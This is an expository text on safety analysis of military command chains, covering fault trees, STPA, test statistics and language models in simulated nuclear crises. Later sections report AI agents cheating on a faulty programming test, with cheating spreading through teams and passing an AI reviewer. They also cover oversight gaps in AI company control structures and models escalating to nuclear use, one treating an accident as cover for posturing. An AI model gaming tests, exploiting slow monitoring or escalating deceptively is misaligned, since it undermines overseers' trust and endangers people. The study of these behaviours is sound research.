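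The register entry for this assumption should give the measured overlap, the versions of both models and the date. If the assumption becomes false in service, nobody is likely to notice, because a shared mistake looks like confirmation in the log. An upgrade to either model should therefore trigger a new measurement, even if the new version scores better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Suppose an upgrade halves each model's error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the second model now repeats 60 per cent of the first one's errors instead of 27 per cent. In 10,000 cases, the pair would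 then miss 30 errors instead of 27.

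## Searching for dangerous combinations with fault trees and control analysis

An assumption register lists beliefs one at a time, but the Black Hawks were lost because several beliefs were false at once. A register of 20 assumptions contains 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, too many to discuss individually, so an analyst needs a way to find the few that lead to harm. To build a *fault tree*, the analyst starts from an accident and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) instead involves listing the commands that people and machines give one another and working out when each would cause harm.

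The example for both fault trees and control analysis is an invented missile battery. Like Patriot, it has an IFF query and semi-automatic and automatic modes. A director at a command post can order its launchers to standby or to ready.

### Building a fault tree

Fault trees come from work on Minuteman, an American nuclear missile kept in underground silos. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories with devising the technique in about 1961 to evaluate the missile's launch-control system for the Air Force. The Air Force then required its contractors to calculate the probability of an inadvertent launch for a later version of the missile. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* set the rules for that work and traced the idea to a Bell safety study of 15 September 1962.

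The plan's sample tree had three main branches. In the first, a fault started the proper launch sequence. In the second, random failures produced the launch events without the sequence. In the third, random failures completed the early steps, and the sequence then started partway through. Fault trees therefore covered some interactions from the beginning, but only those that began with faults.

A tree has an unwanted event at the top and *basic events*, which the analyst does not break down further, at the bottom. Logic gates connect them. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. For the battery in semi-automatic mode, the tree reads:

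- The battery fires at a friendly aircraft if EITHER
  - a fault in the firing circuit launches an interceptor at it, OR
  - all of these are true:
    - the computer classifies the aircraft as hostile, AND
    - the battery gets no friendly reply, because EITHER the aircraft's transponder is silent OR the battery lacks the right codes, AND
    - the operator approves the shot.

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event, so that removing any one of them would prevent it. This tree has three. Two each contain a wrong classification, an operator's approval and one of the two reasons for a missing reply. The third contains only the firing-circuit fault. Analysts look for sets with a single event first, because no other safeguard can prevent the top event once that event occurs.

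To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the input probabilities at AND gates if the events are independent, and adds them at OR gates if the events are rare. Suppose that on any friendly flight the computer classifies the aircraft as hostile one time in 1,000, the transponder is silent one time in 100, the codes are missing one time in 100, and the operator approves a wrong shot one time in ten. The firing circuit fails once in 10 million flights. The chance of a missing reply is then about 0.02, and the chance of a wrong shot is 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.0000001, or about one in 480,000. In a war with 41,000 friendly flights, the expected number of shootdowns would be less than 0.1.

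### Shared causes

That result is wrong if the computer treats a missing reply as evidence of a missile, as Patriot's did in 2003. Suppose it misclassifies a friendly aircraft only when the aircraft fails to answer and also flies like a missile, and that one flight in 20 resembles a missile's. It still makes one mistake in 1,000 flights (0.02 × 0.05), so its test results look the same. But the IFF check has already failed whenever it makes that mistake, so the chance of a wrong shot is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is about 50 times the first answer, or roughly four shootdowns in 41,000 flights.

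Boeing warned of this error in 1963. When branches with a common cause meet at an AND gate, multiplying their probabilities makes the risk look too low. At an OR gate, the error makes the risk look too high, but it is often insignificant. The plan's exact remedy was to write the tree as an algebraic expression and cancel the duplicates. A quicker one was to give all but one copy of the shared event a probability of 1. In the battery's tree, the IFF check then drops out of the multiplication, and the result is again one in 10,000.

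Cancelling works only for shared causes that someone has drawn in the tree. Two checks may depend on the same power supply, software library or training course without anyone noticing. Engineers allow for this by estimating what fraction of each check's failures is shared with the other. Suppose two checks each fail once in 100 times and a tenth of those failures are shared. The probability that a shared cause defeats both checks is 0.001. Each check also fails independently with a probability of 0.009, so the probability of two independent failures at once is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total probability that both checks fail is 0.001081, or about one in 925.

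| Arrangement, with each check failing once in 100 | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|
| Two checks, nothing shared | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two checks, a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
| Three checks, a tenth of failures shared by all | 1 in 999 |
| Two checks, a hundredth of failures shared | 1 in 5,050 |

A third check that shares the same weakness adds almost no safety, whereas separating the two existing checks makes the pair more than five times as safe. Yet organisations usually add a check after an accident, partly because a new check is easier to show to an inquiry.

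The risk also depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. In Boeing's method, the rate at which two faults coincide is the product of their separate rates multiplied by the sum of their durations. If each fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and lasts 48 hours before repair, they coincide about once in 119 years. If one goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours, they coincide about once in 11 years, although neither part is less reliable. This is why a Tornado's transponder is dangerous if it fails without a cockpit warning.

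### When every part meets its specification

One of Boeing's ground rules was to start the analysis from "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated". That was sensible for finding faults in Minuteman's circuits, but it is a poor starting point for finding out whether the design itself is dangerous.

Leveson distinguishes between reliable parts and a safe system. A launcher that fires every time it receives the signal is perfectly reliable, but whether it is safe depends on what sends the signal. A launcher that never works will not shoot down a friendly aircraft, even though it is unreliable.

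Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook the movement of its legs for a touchdown. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in *STPA Handbook* that the software may not have had a requirement to ignore the false signals because it was not supposed to be running when the legs came out. Its engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software then shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. An analyst using a fault tree with boxes for "leg sensor fails" and "software fails" would have given both a low probability and missed the accident.

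*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a case in which Navy aircraft were transporting missiles. One pilot, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed his instructions, and the substitution was a deliberate feature of the software.

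An analyst can add a box for "software substitutes a live missile" to a fault tree, but only after thinking of it. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for aircraft designers, also told analysts to include human error and interactions within the system. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, complained that the method offers no help in choosing which events belong in a tree, so the result depends on the engineer's experience. The method also has no natural stopping point.

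### STPA in four steps

Leveson developed STPA to look for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. The handbook divides it into four steps.

**Step 1: define the losses and hazards.** A *loss* is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, here the death of a friendly aircrew or the destruction of what the battery protects. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. The battery has two:

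- H-1: An interceptor is in flight with no hostile target.
- H-2: A hostile missile is within range and the battery cannot fire at it.

Neither hazard names a component, because a hazard called "transponder failure" would limit the search to a cause the analyst already knew. H-2 is needed because a battery that never fired would avoid H-1. Reversing each hazard gives a *constraint*, such as "no interceptor may fly without a hostile target". The handbook also recommends constraints for when prevention fails, for example that the crew must be able to detect and destroy an interceptor launched by mistake.

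**Step 2 is to draw the control structure**, the diagram of commands and feedback used earlier to map the 1980 warning system. The handbook adds a way to find missing feedback. For each responsibility, the analyst writes down what the person or machine has to know to carry it out, then looks for the arrow that supplies it. Before the director orders launchers to ready, he has to know whether a threat is real and what the battery will do once it can fire, which depends on the battery's mode. If no arrow carries the mode to the command post, the analyst has found a gap without waiting for an accident.

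**Step 3: look for unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst considers each of them for every command in the diagram. For two of the director's orders, the entries might be:

| How the order causes danger | "Launchers to ready" | "Hold fire" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A real missile approaches while the launchers are on standby (H-2) | The computer has classified a friendly aircraft as a missile (H-1) |
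| Given | The battery is in automatic mode and its "missile" is a false track (H-1) | A real missile is approaching (H-2) |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It comes before the crew has switched from automatic to semi-automatic (H-1) | It comes after the interceptor has left (H-1) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because the order is a single event | The director lifts it before anyone has identified the track (H-1), or keeps it on when a real missile appears (H-2) |

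Each full entry lists the command, who gives it, which of the four ways it is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances are essential because a command that was always dangerous would not be in the design. For example, the director's order to ready the launchers is harmless by itself but unsafe while the battery is in automatic mode and displays a false missile track.

**Step 4: explain how it could happen.** The analyst looks for reasons why a competent person would give the unsafe command, and for ways in which a safe command might not be carried out. For the order to ready, a plausible scenario is:

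1. The battery is in automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to approve each shot.
2. Its launchers are on standby as a precaution against mistakes.
3. Radar interference produces a track that the computer classifies as a missile.
4. The director wants to be prepared and orders the launchers to ready. Nothing in the command post shows him the battery's mode.
5. The crew obeys. The launchers can now fire, the computer already has a target, and the battery launches.

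"Ready" has therefore meant "fire", although no equipment has broken and the crew has carried out its orders. This resembles Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. The scenario leads to a testable requirement that a change in launcher status must never cause a shot on its own.

This scenario is easier to derive after the accident than before it. An analyst filling in the table in March 2003 would have had to consider when "ready" might be dangerous, because every command gets the same four rows. Whether he would have written "in automatic mode" depends on whether his diagram showed that the mode changes what the order does.

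### What STPA found in US missile defence

The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of STPA to assess the safety of its Ballistic Missile Defense System, which linked satellites, ships, radars and interceptors from programmes that had developed separately. Pereira and colleagues describe the procedure through a fictional interceptor system. Analysts used worksheets to examine every command in turn, including "fire enable", which allows a launch station to accept launch orders. Failing to send this command might ruin the mission but cannot cause an inadvertent launch. Sending it wrongly, too early or out of order with "fire disable" can leave the station ready to accept the next mistaken command.

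The analysts then looked for ways the station might receive "fire enable" by mistake, and the example describes two. The software was supposed to send it only when an operator had declared weapons free and the system had at least one "active" track, but the specification did not make clear what counted as active. In interviews, the developers explained that operators chose the rules for expiring old tracks. If an operator switched off all of these rules, every track would stay active indefinitely, and a mistaken "weapons free" would enable firing even with no target in the sky.

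The other possibility came from a safeguard against test commands reaching real interceptors. The operators tested the system with a missile simulator, and an earlier analysis had recognised this risk, so the launch station reported whether it was connected to anything live. But the report took a moment to arrive, and until it did, the fire-control computer could send a test command to a live station.

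No component had failed in either case. The specification alone would not have revealed the first, which shows why an analyst also has to talk to people. But the paper does not report how many findings were real or how many of those an ordinary analysis would have missed. It is good evidence that the method can produce this type of finding in a large military system, but we can infer little from it about how often that happens.

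### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim. They write that in every comparison with fault trees and similar techniques, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods did and many more, in less time and for less money. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified its cause.

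Withholding the accident is the right way to run such a test because it removes hindsight. But the claim comes from the method's own developers, and the handbook cites only a collection of workshop presentations to support it. A perfect record is also a little suspicious, since even a better method should occasionally lose to a more talented analyst. A convincing trial would test both methods with equally skilled teams, the same documents and the same number of hours. It would also count the useless scenarios, because a list of 300 scenarios may be less helpful than a list of 20, even if both include the fatal one.

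Studies of past accidents cannot settle the matter either. McCarthy's (2013) thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, which Leveson supervised, applied a related method for investigating accidents to the Tornado shootdown. It examined each level of command to explain why people had acted as they did, and ended with recommendations. This is useful for learning from an accident, but McCarthy already had the official findings, so the thesis doesn't show that the analysis would have predicted the shootdown.

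### Putting a number on accidental nuclear war

Fault trees have a clear advantage when someone needs to estimate a probability. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used them to model inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that governments limit the probability of an accidental launch to, for example, one in 10 million per year. They base this on the regulation of civil nuclear power, where the US regulator had by 1986 set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

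They would calculate the risk partly with *event trees*, which run forward from a first mistake through the safeguards that might stop it. In their example, an AI model in a warning network reports a threat that doesn't exist. Other systems may correct the data, and officers may check the original source. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this false report happens once a year, the other systems and the officers each miss it one time in 100, and leaders act on a surviving false warning one time in 1,000. The yearly risk is then one in 10 million, exactly the limit. But if the systems and the officers share a tenth of their failures, the risk rises to one in 925,000, more than ten times the limit.

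Nobody could confirm either figure from experience. It would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below one in 10 million. The figures have to come from the model, so they are only as good as the estimate of how much the safeguards have in common.

Leveson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. She argues that we can assign a probability to an event only if it follows a statistical pattern, and that software and human behavior do not. She would therefore keep nuclear command systems simple, use as little software in them as possible and exclude AI. Saltini and Pan think such requirements create a false sense of security, because a system can meet all of them and still be too dangerous.

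Each side is partly right. Software that always gives the same output for the same input has no failure rate of its own, but the inputs that expose a design error, such as the Tornado's descent, occur with a frequency that an analyst can often measure. Human decisions are harder to quantify. Boeing, which used flight simulators to measure crews, called putting numbers on human capability "a slow and sometimes painful process". Saltini and Pan acknowledge that their techniques are limited for human and organisational factors, and that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. In that case, governments could learn little from a numerical limit about whether a particular system was safe enough.

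### Recent uses on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems that can act on their own. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled prompts that link each part of a control loop to characteristics of AI, and tried them on an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chats. The prompts cover a simple loop in normal operation but do not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or no single controller, so they would need to be extended for a command with AI models in several layers.

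Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a generic AI company that lets an AI agent write code for its own systems. They rejected fault trees because these trace accidents to component failures and assume a clear triggering event. People may instead lose control of an AI system gradually. They used STPA and two related methods, one of which treats a company's published safety policies as a design document and looks for missing parts.

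The policies named someone who could expand the use of an AI model before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. Four other control actions, including the power to pause a system, also had no named owner. According to the analysis, monitoring with a 30-minute delay may not keep up with an agent that acts much faster, which is the same problem as a headquarters veto that takes effect after the battery has fired. These gaps are in public documents, and companies may have filled them internally. Still, testing the AI model alone would not reveal such gaps, and a buyer could ask a supplier about each of them.

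### Three objections to STPA

**STPA gives no probabilities.** An analysis of a real command chain may produce hundreds of scenarios, and a commander may have money to fix only five. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking scenarios by the losses they lead to. This helps separate a shootdown from a wasted interceptor, but it doesn't show which shootdown scenarios are more likely. Defenders of STPA also point out that numbers can mislead. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a master's thesis, criticises the usual grid of probability against severity because people overlook hazards they cannot quantify. That is a good reason to keep such hazards on the list, but it doesn't help anyone decide which to fix first.

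**The result depends on the analyst.** Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts working from the same sources would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards, but they say the method records each judgement so that others can check it. A fault tree depends at least as much on who draws it, which is a reason to use more than one team with either method.

Comparing two teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios, so if the teams searched independently, its 30 are probably about half of the total. That suggests there are 60 scenarios, of which the teams have found 50. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the number missed is probably higher than ten.

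**Nobody can prove that a control analysis is complete.** The search ends once the analysts have examined every command, which Pereira and colleagues count as an advantage, but it is then complete only for the commands on the diagram. Leveson and Thomas state that a control structure does not usually show physical relationships, such as how close two components are. If neighbouring Patriot radars created the false track near Karbala by picking up each other's signals, no arrow would have represented that influence, because neither battery was commanding or informing the other. An analyst might still have found it in step 4 by asking how a track could be false, though a radar engineer building a fault tree might have found it sooner.

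### Using both methods

For a small piece of hardware with known failure rates, such as the battery's firing circuit, a fault tree is usually enough. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* notes that the technique now has an international standard and that many safety frameworks require it. STPA is a better start for a chain that exists only as a concept, because an analyst can already ask who will command what and what they will know, even though there may be no failure rates yet.

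A working command chain needs both STPA and fault tree analysis, with STPA first. The analyst then puts the worst scenarios into a fault tree, including conditions that are not faults. The scenario in which "ready" means "fire" needs a false track, a battery in automatic mode and an order to bring the launchers to ready. The automatic mode and the order are ordinary events, so they provide very little protection, even though a cut set of three looks well protected. If a false track appears on one night in 1,000, the battery is in automatic mode nine-tenths of the time and the director responds to half of such tracks with the order, the chance of all three occurring together is about one in 2,200 per night.

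The combined tree also shows which numbers are worth measuring. In the corrected tree for semi-automatic mode, making the firing circuit ten times more likely to fail raises the chance of a wrong shot by less than 1 per cent. If the operator approves two wrong shots in ten instead of one, the chance doubles. The operator figure was a guess, so testing the crew should come before further work on the firing circuit.

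## Testing the whole chain, including its people and AI models

A test could replace the guess that operators approve one wrong shot in ten. The simplest test replays the computer's false alarms to a crew and counts how many they approve. But operators in a test room have no director pressing them for a decision, no neighbouring battery reporting the same track and no memory of a false alarm an hour earlier. The computer and the director can pass their own tests under equally quiet conditions. Each layer will then have been tested on inputs its testers chose, not on what the other layers send it in service.

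### Agents that behave differently in a team

AI agents, models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, make this gap easy to measure because a researcher can run the same agent thousands of times, alone and alongside other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this with about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

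When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. An automatic check labelled any code that passed the tests "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the cheating in teams came from the wording of the instructions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated, and Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. A test may therefore give the wrong result if its prompt differs from the operational one by a single sentence.

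Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent when the record already showed it as accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also varied by task. In networks of 256 agents, the share cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but on another problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. These results don't show that AI models classifying radar tracks would copy one another's mistakes. But a good test score alone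 can't rule that out, so a test of several models that share a log should include some wrong classifications already marked as confirmed.

### Designing an end-to-end test

An end-to-end test runs from the sensor signal to the last order, using the real crews, software, links and rules. It should recreate the conditions that caused problems in past accidents.

| Condition | How to create it | What it can expose |
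|---|---|---|
| Realistic base rates | Hide a few test tracks in weeks of recorded ordinary traffic | Crews that have stopped looking closely |
| Ambiguous signals | Replay old false alarms, and add tracks on which experts disagree | Rules that work only for textbook threats |
| Degraded links | Delay or cut a data link without telling the crew | Layers that mistake silence or old data for news |
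| Tired crews | Send the hardest track in the last hour of a night shift | Overrides that take longer than their time budget |
| Changes of alert level | Issue a false intelligence report, then withdraw it | Thresholds that all drop together, or never go back up |
| An opponent who reacts | Give a separate team the other side's sensors, forces and orders | Precautions that look like an attack |

The six conditions, each present or absent, give 64 combinations, too many to test with live crews. Six well-chosen combinations cover every present-or-absent pairing of any two conditions, and twelve do the same for any three. The planners should add some real threats and the worst scenarios from the control analysis, such as the one in which "ready" means "fire".

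Surprise tests are harder to arrange. People look more carefully when they know a test is under way, but test data on a live system can cause a real alert, as it did at NORAD in 1979. One compromise is to tell crews that test tracks will appear in the next three months, without saying when, and to remove the missiles from the launchers for the shifts when the tests take place. Someone outside the chain also needs the power to stop the test and a prepared message for doing so.

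### What a clean record proves

Suppose the chain fires wrongly with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a wrong shot is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the tester can therefore say only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent. If each run represents one friendly flight, that is a long way from what an air defence force needs:

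| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong shots this would allow in 41,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 410 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 |
| 61,500 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 |

The last row is the Patriot force's actual rate in 2003. Hawaii's 26 successful practice runs would put the bound at about 11 per cent even if every run had been a fair test of the alert procedure. With one failure in *n* runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n.

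Runs are often less independent than they look. If ten crews do 30 runs each, some crews might trust the screen while others question it. In the extreme case, each crew always behaves the same way, so the test has ten independent trials instead of 300. Even if none of the ten crews fired, as many as 26 per cent of all crews could still do so.

The whole chain can also pass a test that shows little about its later layers. If the battery's crew wrongly approves 12 of 300 tracks and headquarters stops all 12, the chain has a perfect record. But headquarters has been tested on only 12 wrong approvals, so the share it lets through in the long run could still be as high as 22 per cent. The log should therefore record every layer's decisions.

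Testers can learn more from each run by starting it close to the danger. In the corrected fault tree, one friendly flight in 1,000 fails to answer, resembles a missile and gets a hostile symbol. If 300 runs all start from that point and end without a shot, the upper bound on the chance of firing at an ordinary friendly flight is about one in 100,000. This depends on the one-in-1,000 figure being right. These runs also show crews doubtful tracks far more often than real shifts would, and a crew that sees one every half hour will be more alert than a crew that sees one a month. It makes sense to do many such runs, then a few long, mostly empty shifts to measure how much worse crews perform when doubtful tracks are rare. If crews approve 5 per cent of wrong tracks in the short runs and 15 per cent on the long shifts, the tester should triple the estimate.

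### What simulation adds

A computer can simulate ten million flights overnight, including situations that nobody would create with real forces, such as the loss of two headquarters during an attack. Simulation helps testers choose which of the 64 combinations to test live and find which inputs change the result most.

In a simulation, the statistical bound applies only to the simulated chain. If the simulation wrongly treated the IFF check as independent, as the battery's first fault tree did, it would produce about 21 wrong shots in ten million flights instead of about 1,000. More runs would make that figure more precise but would not correct the error.

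A simulation relies on the modeller's assumptions about how people react, how far their errors depend on one another and what the opponent does. The best way to check these assumptions is to record the simulation's prediction before a live exercise and compare it with the result. If the simulation predicts that crews will approve 10 per cent of wrong tracks and they approve 30 per cent, the exercise has revealed an error that more simulated flights could not.

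### Language models in simulated crises

Simulations now include language models both to test how the models behave, because military staffs have begun to use them, and as cheap stand-ins for human commanders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the subject by testing five models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. It chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored for escalation from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results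 with 12 newer models in 2025.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued that the alarm was premature. They repeated one of the 2024 scenarios with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each setting. Making the model's answers less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Instructing it to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. This shows how much escalation depends on the prompt, but the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. It counted false alarms but not misses, so a model that recommended restraint during a real attack would have scored well.

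In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

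GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Tests limited to open-ended crises would have made it look restrained. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the story. The game's rules may also explain some of the escalation, because territory shifted each turn toward the side that had acted more forcefully, and a side could win by gaining enough of it, although fighting also wore down both sides' forces.

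A smaller experiment by League and Dawson (2026), *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, points the same way. It let models describe their moves freely in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They launched nuclear weapons only when that side was also given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and could not tell whether the objective or the free choice of moves explained the difference from Payne's results.

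The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), replaces game play with repeated questions. It put 151 scenarios by international relations experts to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, though use alone stayed below 2 per cent for every model. The average combined rate of threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the combined rate by up to eight percentage points.

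The same model often changed its answer when the researchers repeated a question with the options in a different order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Five runs can also easily miss rare answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of its five answers will include one. Consistency does not guarantee safety either, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, chose nuclear use most often.

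The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested this, and according to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Few studies compare models with people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in that study as "significantly more aggressive", but its abstract says only that their responses "can be more aggressive". *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six newer models the same reading material and choice of actions that students had received in four university simulations. The comparison is fair, but it is with students rather than staff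 officers.

### Whether these games predict what a staff will do

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, objected that games between models provide data on models, not on the human behaviour behind wars. They were not surprised that models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, added that human players bring grudges, loyalties and poor memories to a game, and that professional wargames have rarely used models as independent players.

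*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) raises the problem of models that also act as referees, since the same kind of system then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. The paper accepts wargames as stress tests that can expose failures, but not as evidence that a model is safe to use. The 3/n rule supports this view, because 21 peaceful games would have proved very little, whereas a single nuclear strike in a game proves that a model can recommend one.

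In reply, Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation. League and Dawson concluded that wargames need to give AI models the roles they will have in real decisions, and that researchers must first calibrate both the models and the games.

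The critics are right that models cannot yet replace human players. Their objection matters less when the model is itself one of the layers under test, but then the test should measure how much the model's advice changes what officers do, and none of these model-only games does that. Experiments on human review suggest that the effect depends heavily on the reviewers and the task. A command could measure it by giving the same crisis to a group of staffs and letting a random half consult the model, which sometimes gives bad advice. The test would need many staffs, because if 6 of 20 escalated wrongly with the model and 2 of 20 without it, the difference could easily be chance.

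A model that filters radar tracks needs a different test from one that recommends strategy. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Testers would learn a great deal about such a filter by replaying old false alarms and real launches, but almost nothing from a wargame.

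### Two chains that watch each other

The opponent in most tests follows a script, but a real opponent has its own sensors, thresholds and standing orders. In the following invented crisis, countries A and B both have rules meant only to protect their own forces.

1. A faulty sensor in A reports a possible missile launch. Under A's rules, bomber crews start their engines, so that the bombers could escape an attack.
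2. B detects the engines. Under B's rules, mobile missiles leave their garages whenever A's bombers prepare to fly, because parked missiles are easy targets.
3. A's officers have almost dismissed the first warning when they see B's missiles moving. Their rules treat this as a sign of attack, and the bombers take off.
4. B sees bombers in the air and gives its missile commanders permission to fire if they lose contact with headquarters.
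5. A finds the faulty sensor. But B's missiles really are in the field, so A keeps its bombers up, and B keeps its missiles out because of the bombers.

At step 3, A's officers mistakenly treat B's reaction as independent evidence. Suppose that on an ordinary day B's missiles are 20 times as likely to leave their garages if B is planning an attack as if it is not. If the odds against an attack start at 999 to 1, seeing the missiles leave shortens them to about 50 to 1. A second sign of the same strength would make an attack about 29 per cent likely. But under B's rules, the missiles leave whenever A's bombers prepare to fly, whatever B intends. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds should hardly change. To recognise this, A's officers need to know B's rules and remember what B could see them doing.

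Whether the reactions die out depends on both sides. If each side answers a step up by the other with 0.8 of a step on average, the reaction shrinks to 64 per cent of its size with each full exchange. If the figure is 1.2, which both governments might regard as a moderate response, the reaction grows by 44 per cent with each exchange and is about six times as large after five.

In Payne's games, when a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents. In its written reasoning in one game, Claude treated its own accident as useful cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Across all the games, opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

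Communication may help. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had models from three companies play a game in which each side could attack or do nothing, and attacking a passive opponent brought the best result. Without messages, 65 per cent of 80 two-player games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round, as did 81 per cent of three-player games. When two players could exchange non-binding messages, the figure fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. The rules rewarded a first strike, so the percentages are weak evidence about how real states would behave, but the drop suggests that even unenforceable messages can matter. In the invented crisis, A could have told B about the warning before starting any engines, though B would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

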